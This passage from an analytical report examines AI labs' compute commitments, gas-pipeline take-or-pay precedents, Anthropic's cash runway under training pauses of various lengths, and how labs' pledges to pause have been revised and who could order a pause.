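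In the July presentation, OpenAI also planned more compute while lowering its forecast of the cash it would burn through 2030, from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. The presentation assumed revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. By October, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than it had previously signaled, according to a Financial Times report that Mark cites. If that shortfall lasts, OpenAI may have to cut its plan again, and this time its contracts could limit how much it can cut.

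### The gas pipelines that bought too much

American gas pipeline companies faced that problem in the 1980s. At the time, they bought gas from producers and resold it to local utilities. During the shortages of the 1970s they had to cut deliveries, which led to lawsuits and angered politicians. Watkiss (1988) argues in *Deregulatory Myopia* that they reacted by buying too much gas when it became available, at excessive prices and with high minimum purchases. One common clause required the company to pay for 75 percent of what each well could deliver, whether it took the gas or not. The labs' rush to reserve compute in 2026 clearly resembles this, since both groups signed long contracts after running short.

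Take-or-pay terms also had a sound purpose. Masten and Crocker (1985), in *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts*, argued that they give the buyer a reason to keep its promise except when the gas would be worth more elsewhere. The idea works the same way for compute. Let p be the contract price, s what the supplier could get from another customer, v what the capacity is worth to the buyer, and d the payment the buyer owes if it declines the capacity. A buyer will take the capacity when

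v − p ≥ −d, or v ≥ p − d.

The capacity goes to whoever values it more if the buyer takes it only when v is at least s. That requires

d = p − s.

In the earlier example of a $10 billion contract for chips that another customer would rent for $7 billion, the best payment for declining the chips is $3 billion, the same as ordinary damages. Under a full take-or-pay clause, the payment would be $10 billion, so the lab would keep chips worth only $1 billion to it while the other customer went without. A right to sublet would prevent this waste, because the lab could rent the chips to that customer for $7 billion. A full take-or-pay clause makes most sense for a data center with no other likely tenant.

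Masten and Crocker found that price controls had pushed the gas minimums above the efficient level. Producers could not charge more than the legal maximum, so they asked pipelines to guarantee larger volumes instead. No government caps the price of compute, so price controls do not explain the labs' contracts, but compute suppliers' need to borrow against guaranteed payments may have a similar effect.

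### How the liabilities grew

By 1982 gas supply had begun to exceed demand, and warm winters, a recession and cheap oil then reduced demand, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Petitioner v. Associated Gas Distributors, et al* (1989). Pipelines could not resell all the gas they had promised to buy. Their trade association estimated that unpaid take-or-pay claims rose from $4.7 billion at the end of 1984 to $10 billion at the end of 1986. The association had a reason to stress the burden, and producers disputed its size. *Resolving take-or-pay liabilities*, a paper from the American Petroleum Institute, found that producers had waived or renegotiated many claims between 1980 and 1984 and that pipelines had paid far less than they had predicted.

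The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then made the pipelines' position worse. Local utilities had owed the pipelines minimum payments, but in 1984 FERC's Order 380 removed the cost of gas from those minimums. Utilities could then buy gas elsewhere, while the pipelines still owed their producers. In 1985, Order 436 encouraged pipelines to carry gas that their customers had bought directly from producers, which further reduced the pipelines' own sales. Masten (1988), in *Minimum Bill Contracts*, questioned whether regulators should weaken minimum payment terms, because these terms can help both sides adapt to uncertain demand.

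Anthropic has the same mismatch between customers who can leave and minimums it must pay, though no regulator caused it.

Many pipelines ended up in court. William Watson, a Denver lawyer, counted 382 oil and gas cases by mid-1987, most of them involving take-or-pay terms. Texas Lawyer (2023) reports that pipelines typically claimed force majeure because of federal regulation and generally lost. Watkiss mentions an exception from 1988, when a federal court in Oklahoma accepted Order 380 as an excuse under a particular contract. A few precedents would therefore support a lab that cited a new AI law to get out of a compute contract, but many would count against it.

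### What the pipelines paid to get out

In 1987 a federal appeals court told FERC to deal with the take-or-pay problem or explain why it would not. FERC responded with Order 500, which spread the cost among producers, pipelines and customers. A pipeline could refuse to carry a producer's gas unless the producer counted that gas toward the pipeline's unpaid minimums. If a pipeline absorbed between a quarter and a half of its settlement costs, it could bill its customers directly for an equal amount and try to recover the rest through surcharges.

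By the end of 1989 pipelines had paid producers about $8.6 billion, an average of 18.6 cents for each dollar of liability. The pipelines bore $3.4 billion of that, or about 7 cents per dollar of liability, and passed the rest on to customers.

The 18.6-cent figure may make the settlements look more generous to pipelines than they were. The settlements released pipelines from about $16 billion of existing claims and $28 billion of payments not yet due. If the whole $8.6 billion had gone toward the existing claims, producers would have received about 54 cents on the dollar for them. *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) gives the average buyout rate for mid-1989 as "370 on the dollar," probably a misprint for 37 cents.

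The Justice Department credits Order 500 with encouraging these settlements, but the pipelines' association viewed the order less favorably. In the same article, the association reports that less than 2 percent of the gas that pipelines carried in mid-1989 earned them any credit against their minimums. A court also struck down FERC's method of dividing direct bills among customers, because it charged them based on gas they had declined to buy years before. The pipelines still had $2.3 billion of unresolved claims in September 1989, even with a regulator pressing both sides to settle.

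Columbia Gas, a large pipeline company, did not settle with its producers in time. It was paying up to $6.70 per thousand cubic feet when the market price was about $1.20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Gas Facing Loss of $1 Billion*. It considered offering producers up to $600 million in promissory notes to change their contracts. After it filed for bankruptcy in 1991, a judge let it reject the contracts over the producers' objections, as the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Gas Gets Court OK to Void Costly Contracts* reported. The producers could still claim damages, so leaving the contracts was probably expensive even through bankruptcy. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Columbia Gas Files Bankruptcy Plans* puts the sum set aside for them at about $1.2 billion, twice the most Columbia had considered offering, though the two sums may cover different claims.

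### Bargaining in a glut and in a shortage

The gas settlements show that buyers can escape much of a take-or-pay debt when demand falls across a whole industry. If Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers released it from all $276.2 billion of its minimums on similar terms, it would pay about $51 billion at 18.6 cents on the dollar and about $149 billion at 54 cents. That range is too wide for a board to rely on, and labs would be at a disadvantage compared with the pipelines. Gas producers that released a pipeline could keep their gas and sell it later, but a cloud company cannot store unused computing time, and its chips lose value while they sit idle. Labs also have no regulator to let them pass their costs on to customers.

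Some suppliers could hold out longer than others. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees little near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies but more for firms that specialize in compute, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). The specialists rely on expensive financing and continued demand for the capacity they lease. Amazon or Google could wait, but a specialist that needed cash might accept a quick settlement unless its lenders had the right to block it.

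None of the gas or AI cases involved a deliberate pause, which would change the bargaining. Pipeline companies could credibly tell producers that they were unable to pay, but a supplier would be less willing to forgive a lab that had plenty of cash and chose to stop. However, a lab that paused alone during a shortage could return capacity that other customers wanted, which the pipeline companies could not do. Meta's interest in Abilene and the reuse of Microsoft's abandoned plans suggest that such an exit could be cheap. A joint pause would be closer to the gas market of 1983, when many buyers had too much gas at the same time.

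A lab that intended to resume training might also ask to use its compute later instead of asking for a discount. Gas contracts typically gave a pipeline about five years to take gas it had already paid for. With a similar right, a lab could keep paying its minimums through a one-year pause and use the missed capacity afterward. The supplier would get its money on time, so it might agree to this more readily than to a discount. But the supplier would have to set aside chips for the lab in later years, and the lab would need enough cash to pay for a year of compute it was not using.

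## Whether a lab could stop training and still pay its bills

A lab that keeps its compute contracts while it pauses training has to pay for them with revenue, savings or money from new investors. Anthropic's filings contain enough detail to estimate how long it could do this. Estimates for OpenAI are much rougher because its finances are publicly known mainly from leaks.

### What Anthropic has in the bank

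According to Sean, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September 2026, a total of $131.9 billion. It could also borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit lines.

Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to a report from the day it set the price (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). The underwriters later bought another 147 million shares at $83 each. In all, Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, most of them its suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). Adding both to the September balance gives $249.5 billion before fees, so the calculation below starts from $249 billion.

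Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, even though the company reported a net loss of $104.0 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Those changes used no cash.

### What it would have to pay

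Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the year from October 2026. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or $39.5 billion a year at that pace. The calculation replaces the current compute bill with the $70.7 billion. Adding the two would count much of the same compute twice, because the $70.7 billion includes payments on contracts that Anthropic already uses.

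The first-year total probably leaves out some of what SpaceX would charge. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divides a slightly earlier total of $69.8 billion into about $45.8 billion in longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion in conditional or terminable ones. If those categories do not overlap, about $20 billion remains, which is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX before it could leave. If Anthropic paused but kept the SpaceX chips, it would have to pay up to $37 billion a year more. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before any other supplier, and the calculation assumes that Anthropic gives notice as early as it can.

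Costs other than compute are harder to find. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, so its adjusted costs were about $14.4 billion. Subtracting compute leaves roughly $4.5 billion for salaries, sales and everything else, or $18 billion a year. The adjusted figures exclude share-based pay and non-cash donations, so they are a reasonable guide to cash spending. They imply a surplus of $2.5 billion for the quarter. Mowshowitz gives a cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half, which leaves about $2.7 billion for the third quarter, so the estimate is probably close.

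For longer pauses, the calculation uses the later payments in the EconoTimes schedule, which average $117.2 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The $451.6 billion due before 2031 includes the first year's $70.7 billion.

### Pauses of 90 days, one year and three years

| | First year | Each later year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute commitments | $70.7bn | $117.2bn |
| Other cash costs | $18bn | $18bn |
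| Revenue, if it stays flat | $67.8bn | $67.8bn |
| Revenue, if it falls by half | $50.9bn | $33.9bn |

The calculation assumes the pause starts on October 1, 2026, to match the payment schedule, with the money from the share sale already in the bank. Ninety days counts as a quarter of a year, and payments are spread evenly within each period. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic keeps all its staff, pays no tax, earns no interest, borrows nothing and gets no extra income from its idle chips. In the second revenue case, sales fall steadily to half their starting level during the first year and then stay there.

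With flat revenue, a one-year pause would change Anthropic's cash by

67.8 − (70.7 + 18) = −20.9,

so it would use $20.9 billion.

| Length of pause | Cash used, flat revenue | Cash left | Cash used, revenue falls by half | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $5bn | $244bn | $6bn | $243bn |
| One year | $21bn | $228bn | $38bn | $211bn |
| Three years | $156bn | $93bn | $240bn | $9bn |

Anthropic could afford the 90-day pause. Even if half its revenue disappeared on the first day, it would use about $14 billion, less than 6 percent of its cash. It could also afford a year-long pause, with or without that loss of revenue.

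The third year of a pause is much more dangerous, mainly because the compute bill rises by two-thirds after the first year. If revenue had fallen by half, Anthropic would end a three-year pause with too little cash to cover another month of bills. Its lenders and suppliers would have lost confidence long before then, and few companies in that position could restart a large training program.

If its revenue stayed flat, Anthropic could pay everything scheduled before the end of 2030 and have about $9 billion left. After that, its commitments fall to an average of about $30 billion a year, which is less than the revenue it would have left after other costs. But Anthropic would run short before 2031 if its revenue settled even 4 percent below the third-quarter level and nothing else changed.

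The share sale made a long pause much more affordable. Starting from September's $131.9 billion, Anthropic would have run out of money after about two years and eight months if revenue had stayed flat, or a little under two years if it had fallen by half. However, the sale also gave Anthropic many more shareholders who expect growth.

Even if Anthropic could pay for a pause, it might still be expensive. Cape Fear Advisors projected that Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters would be $81.7 billion if growth continued to slow and $193.6 billion if growth kept its third-quarter pace. Flat revenue would be $14 billion to $126 billion below those projections. Some of that lost revenue would have gone to costs, but at the upper end of the range, the lost growth would matter far more to shareholders than the $21 billion of cash.

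### Which assumptions matter most

No plausible change to the assumptions would make the 90-day pause unaffordable. The one-year result depends mostly on revenue. In the three-year pause with falling revenue, Anthropic's cash ends so close to zero that many small changes could decide whether the company survives. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in that case.

| Changed assumption | Cash after three years |
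|---|---|
| Revenue stays flat | $93bn |
| Anthropic drops every conditional or terminable commitment | about $68bn |
| Compute payments grow by a steady 25 percent a year | $44bn |
| Anthropic recovers a tenth of its compute bill | $39bn |
| Revenue starts at $80bn a year | $30bn |
| Cash earns 4 percent interest | $27bn |
| **No change** | **$9bn** |
| Other costs are a quarter higher | −$5bn |
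| Revenue halves again in each later year | −$21bn |
| Anthropic never sold the shares | −$109bn |

After the share sale, the path of revenue matters most. Three of the other changes are quite likely to help Anthropic. Its payments will probably rise gradually instead of jumping in October 2027, and an increase of about 25 percent a year would fit the published totals. Its cash will earn some interest. Sacra estimates that revenue had already reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, though a rate based on a recent month can exceed what a company later collects.

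The figure for conditional commitments is more speculative. About $209.5 billion of the payments due after September 2027, roughly a quarter of the total, depended on conditions or came with some right to terminate. The table is based on the assumptions that such payments also make up a quarter of the bill in the second and third years and that Anthropic could avoid them all. Whether it could avoid them would depend partly on its suppliers' finances. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. If lenders stopped financing AI data centers, Anthropic might therefore owe less just as new money became harder to raise.

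The calculation also leaves out financing that Anthropic has already arranged. Its credit lines and the Broadcom notes that Rijo describes, which are for chip rent, could together cover about $57 billion, or nearly seven more months of the third-year shortfall.

Google's promised investment would be a less certain source of cash. Zinner explains that the $20 billion still available shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, and Google did buy shares in the private sale. The revenue targets attached to the money would matter less at first, because they are based on revenue over the previous twelve months, which responds slowly to a pause. Anthropic's twelve-month revenue was only about $35 billion in September, so it would rise to $51 billion over the next year even as monthly sales fell by half. Anthropic might keep meeting the targets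 for some time, depending on how quickly they rise.

### Why revenue might fall

At the end of September, Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, about ten weeks' worth at the third-quarter pace. Customers who pay by usage can cut their spending on Claude without cancelling anything, by sending their next task to another model.

Usage pricing helped Anthropic while demand grew. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Few would have signed a contract for nine times their current usage, but usage pricing let them reach that level without one, and they could cut back just as freely.

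Large customers add to the risk. The five largest supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, so losing two or three of them could noticeably reduce sales within a quarter. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic has been trying to protect itself by offering businesses lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. If enough customers accepted, the company would be better able to survive a pause, because fixed income would cover some of its fixed bills.

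Prices would probably fall during a pause even if customers stayed. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.4 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. Four similar cuts in a year would lower revenue by 13 percent if usage stayed the same. A lab with new models can charge a premium for the best one and sell the older ones cheaply. A paused lab would have no new model to charge a premium for, and open-weight models would keep pushing down the prices of its existing ones.

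Some customers might cut back for reasons unrelated to a pause. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, many of which had not gained the value they expected from AI. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. A paused lab looking for new income might also launch products that compete with its customers' and lose their business.

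### How fast customers leave an older model

Users often leave individual models within months. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. About 40 percent of users who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in its launch month were still using it five months later, one of the better retention rates in the study. If users kept leaving at that rate, about 11 percent would remain after a year.

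Many of those users probably moved to newer models from Anthropic, so the company kept their business. In 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build products on language models. Over the previous year, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 11 percent had changed supplier, and 23 percent had done neither.

A paused lab would have no newer model to offer the 66 percent. It would lose only the 11 percent who normally change supplier if all of the 66 percent stayed, and 77 percent if they all left for a better model. The assumption that revenue falls by half lies between these limits. However, the survey counted companies rather than spending, and heavy users have more to gain by switching.

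More recent evidence suggests that switching between suppliers is now common. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who sees the same switching and wants customers to settle on one supplier. A company with accounts at both can move a task in hours, though software that its engineers have tested carefully with one model may take longer to move.

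None of this evidence comes from a lab that had announced it would stop improving its models. The closest case is Anthropic's weaker third quarter, when its revenue still grew by 47 percent, but customers then had good reason to expect another Claude model soon. If a lab announced a long pause, its customers might start looking for a replacement before rivals had pulled ahead, though many might wait if the pause had a fixed end date.

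### OpenAI's larger shortfall

Even without a pause, OpenAI projected spending $278 billion more cash than it took in from 2026 to 2030, an average of about $56 billion a year, according to the July presentation reported by Stan. It has not published its current cash balance or the dates of its compute payments, so outsiders cannot repeat the Anthropic calculation for OpenAI.

But the forecast does give a rough idea of what a pause would add. OpenAI expected revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Suppose a pause held revenue at the 2026 level for one more year, and growth then resumed along the planned path. Every later year's revenue would arrive a year late. By the end of 2030, OpenAI would have had an extra year at $36 billion and would not yet have reached the year at $350 billion. Its total revenue over the period would be lower by

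350 − 36 = 314

billion dollars, whatever growth it had planned for the years between. If its spending stayed the same, its need for outside money would rise from $278 billion to $592 billion.

OpenAI could avoid some of that by spending less. Its $856 billion spending plan exceeds its signed contracts by about $126 billion, so at least that much was probably not yet under contract. Cutting that amount would reduce the need for outside money to $466 billion, still about two-thirds more than planned. OpenAI could cut further if some of its contracts are easy to leave or some payments fall due after 2030. The estimate also depends on a very ambitious revenue forecast. If revenue was going to fall short of $350 billion anyway, a pause would cost OpenAI less, but the company would have needed more outside money even without a pause.

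In a pause, OpenAI would therefore need more money from investors much sooner than Anthropic would. At its average rate of cash use, OpenAI would need about $14 billion to cover 90 days, not counting lost sales. That is small next to the $122 billion it raised in early 2026, but the company was already expected to need new funding in 2027. A pause in the middle of a funding round could cost it much more than a pause of the same length just after the round closed.

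### How Google differs

Google could pay for a pause out of its other businesses. Its parent, Alphabet, generated about $165 billion of cash from its operations in 2025, mostly from advertising, and spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment. The remaining $73 billion is almost twice the $38 billion that Anthropic would lose in a bad year, so Alphabet could have covered a loss of that size without selling shares or borrowing.

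Google would also have less reason to leave chips idle, since it can use its TPUs for search, video and cloud customers as well as its Gemini models. It could cut future orders with less risk to its survival, because advertisers would keep paying while it paused Gemini training.

Even so, Google has less spare cash than the 2025 figures suggest. In February 2026 Alphabet expected to roughly double its capital spending that year, to between $175 billion and $185 billion. If it paused training after placing those orders, it too would have to find other uses for expensive equipment. Its rivals' AI products also compete with its search engine, so a long pause could eventually reduce the advertising income Google would need to fund the pause. Google could afford to pause for much longer than either of the other two, but it might not be more willing to do so.

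### Modeling a 90-day delay in advance

In the 90-day test that Sharma recommends to boards, the finance chief would work out the company's computing bills, what it would still owe its customers, and how a delay would affect its cash, its forecasts to investors and its employees' pay. Sharma treats 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for every delay.

The test concerns a delayed launch, which can cost less than a pause because the lab may keep training. Anthropic would mainly lose the revenue that a new model would have brought in. If a delay held revenue flat for a quarter when it would otherwise have grown 47 percent, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in sales. It has more than enough cash to cover that loss, but it would probably miss its forecasts, and its share price could fall sharply.

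A lower share price would also affect employees. Anthropic's third-quarter figures imply that it paid staff roughly $1.1 billion in shares. If the shares lost half their value and Anthropic made up the difference in cash, it would spend about $0.6 billion more each quarter, which it could easily afford. Employees who already held shares, including the executives deciding on a delay, would lose far more.

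Anthropic would pass a 90-day cash test under almost any assumption, so its board would learn little from it about whether the company could afford to stop training for longer. A better test would assume a pause of two or three years, a fall in revenue by half, and the larger compute payments of 2028 and 2029. OpenAI's board would learn more from the 90-day test, particularly if the company's finance chief assumed that the next funding round arrived late. Each board could repeat its test before the company signs another large compute contract, when it can still ask for a shorter term or a right to end the contract early.

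## Whether labs' pledges to pause are credible

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised the kind of planning that Sharma recommends, saying it would “manage our plans and finances to support a pause” in training if one proved necessary. The version in force since July 2026 contains no such promise. Between the two versions, the company signed most of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments.

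Labs' pledges to pause are voluntary, and the companies that made them have rewritten them several times. If labs reliably kept their pledges, the size of their compute bills would matter less, because they would already have decided to bear the cost.

### What each lab has promised

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic would test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, had grown fourfold. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the danger was real, training could resume only after Anthropic had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. Anthropic also said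 that another company's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that the pause commitment was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect."

By May 2025, Anthropic's pledge to pause training if its security fell behind had a wider exception. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

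Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither commitment applies if rivals are close behind with weak safeguards, or if Anthropic cannot tell how good their safeguards are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

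In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most valuable work) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and doesn't specify who decides whether a rival qualifies.

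Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, needs them during development, and OpenAI would halt work until it had specified adequate ones. The wording of Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is weaker. If the company's available safeguards could not handle a model, its response "may" include putting development on hold.

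| Policy | Trigger | Promised action | Who decides | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Sept 2023 | Test warning before the next safeguards are ready | Pause training | Management; board approves policy changes | Extreme emergency only |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Model past the automated-research threshold, plus evidence about rivals | Delay development and release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The promise depends on what rivals do |
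| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist | Not specified | A rival's lead is the trigger |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, Apr 2025 | "Critical" capability without adequate safeguards | Halt development | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | May lower requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
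| Google DeepMind framework, Feb 2025 | Warning that available safeguards may not suffice | May put development on hold | Internal safety councils | Adoption may depend on whether others do the same |

By the spring of 2025, all three companies had left themselves room to respond to rivals. Anthropic's 2023 promise was the outlier, and the company brought it closer to the others when it rewrote the promise in February 2026.

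### Policy changes and compute deals

Critics have noticed that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause while it was raising money and buying compute. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says the company first dropped its binding commitment, then raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and finally warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to keep building. The table lists the main revisions at all three companies alongside the nearest large deals or spending plans.

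| Date | Revision | Company's stated reason | Nearest large deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic replaces fixed tests with broader assessments | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious | Amazon invests a further $4bn, Nov 2024 |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind revises its framework | Experience with the first version and advice from experts | Alphabet plans $75bn of capital spending, same day |
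| Apr 2025 | OpenAI revises its framework and adds the clause on rivals | Sharper focus on the most severe risks | Stargate, Jan 2025; CoreWeave, Mar 2025 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders | The threats at that level did not call for it | — |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Ambiguous tests, slow regulation, safeguards too hard for one company | Microsoft, Nov 2025; Google, Broadcom and Amazon, Apr 2026 |
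| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its automated-research threshold | To capture the start of self-accelerating progress | AMD, July 2026; Lambda and Nscale, Aug 2026 |

The timing of compute deals is weak evidence that they led labs to weaken their pledges to pause. The companies have announced so many deals that almost any revision to a pledge falls within a few months of one. Alphabet, for instance, published its 2025 spending plan on the same day as Google DeepMind's revised safety framework, and nobody has suggested that one caused the other. Faster progress and stronger competition could also lead a lab both to buy more compute and to drop a promise to pause even if its competitors don't.

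Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy also began well before most of the contracts. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for it since February 2025, nine months before the Microsoft deal. At the higher safety levels, the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years. He thought pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire.

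Anthropic's official explanation for the rewrite is similar. Anthropic (2026) argued that its tests could no longer show that biological risks were low, but couldn't show they were high either, so reaching a threshold did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Karnofsky presents the rewrite mainly as a way to fix design flaws. The company cited “heightened competition” and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

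Karnofsky's account is also the best evidence that money mattered. He writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because its policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. Larger compute bills would make a pause more damaging and so increase that pressure, even if no contract directly caused the rewrite of the policy.

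He also doubts that a policy like this one would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. He thinks a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies, although he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments in favor of arguments that seem reasonable to the company, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

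### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it “may imminently meet” the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, Rijo reported. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

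A lab can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says is not close. The second is for the rate of progress to double, so that two years' progress happens in one, with AI plausibly a main reason and further acceleration likely. If compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, models improve as if compute had grown 9-fold. At double the rate, they would improve as if compute had grown 81-fold in a year.

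It is hard to tell whether a lab has reached that point. The nonprofit evaluator METR calculated from Anthropic's private August figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, after another 11 weeks with internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that much of this speedup came from AI's own help.

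Outsiders cannot check the November determination in the same way, because Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential. The company has also acknowledged that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. A pledge that depends on this threshold could therefore take effect late, or after a long argument about whether it applies.

Anthropic's policy lists steps to take once the threshold is met, including ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behavior and outside review of risk reports. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. The promise to delay depends on whether Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold, and on evidence about rivals. Anthropic does not think its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has reached the threshold, although it calls that assessment uncertain. Its recent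 six-week delay of pretraining goes beyond the listed steps.

Under the policy it abandoned in February, Anthropic might have had to stop. That policy set a similar threshold at roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute within a year, and Karnofsky expected that crossing it would have meant a pause or slowdown. The two definitions differ, so the old one may not have applied in November. But Anthropic dropped its promise less than nine months before it reached the kind of progress the promise covered.

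### Who could order a pause

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development should go ahead. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The board could presumably overrule them under its ordinary management powers. The trust has no general power to stop a training run, but it can change who sits on the board.

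The trust has more say when Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report. This could be an important check in a close race, when a lab would probably rely on that argument. But Sharma asks who would ensure that management sought the approvals first, and how the company would settle a disagreement.

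The founders could also limit the trust's influence. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Outside shareholders have little power to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma reports that an investor or group would need to hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year before suing, and keep that stake throughout the case.

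The prospectus is more specific about releasing models than about training them. A team of specialists checks each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and Anthropic may then delay the release, limit access or withhold the model. A board committee helps oversee this work. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, and he thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

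OpenAI's leaders decide first whether to release a model, but a committee of its nonprofit's board can stop the release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured that power for the committee when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It makes OpenAI's commitment on releases harder to abandon than a policy the company can rewrite by itself. The power does not clearly extend to training a model that OpenAI has no immediate plan to release.

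### Models that labs held back

Labs have held back finished models several times. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages, finishing that November. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic may have given up an early lead in a market soon worth billions of dollars, though it had no large compute contracts to pay for at the time.

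The most prominent recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations, including large technology companies, access to the model so that they could repair their systems first, but did not sell it to the general public. It offered these organizations up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision, so the case is better evidence of the company's judgment than of the strength of its pledge.

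The restriction probably cost Anthropic some revenue, but perhaps less than it seems. Compute was so short that spring that the company might have struggled to serve a large new model to all its customers anyway. The limited release also let big companies see what the model could do. By November, Anthropic had released a later model in the same line.

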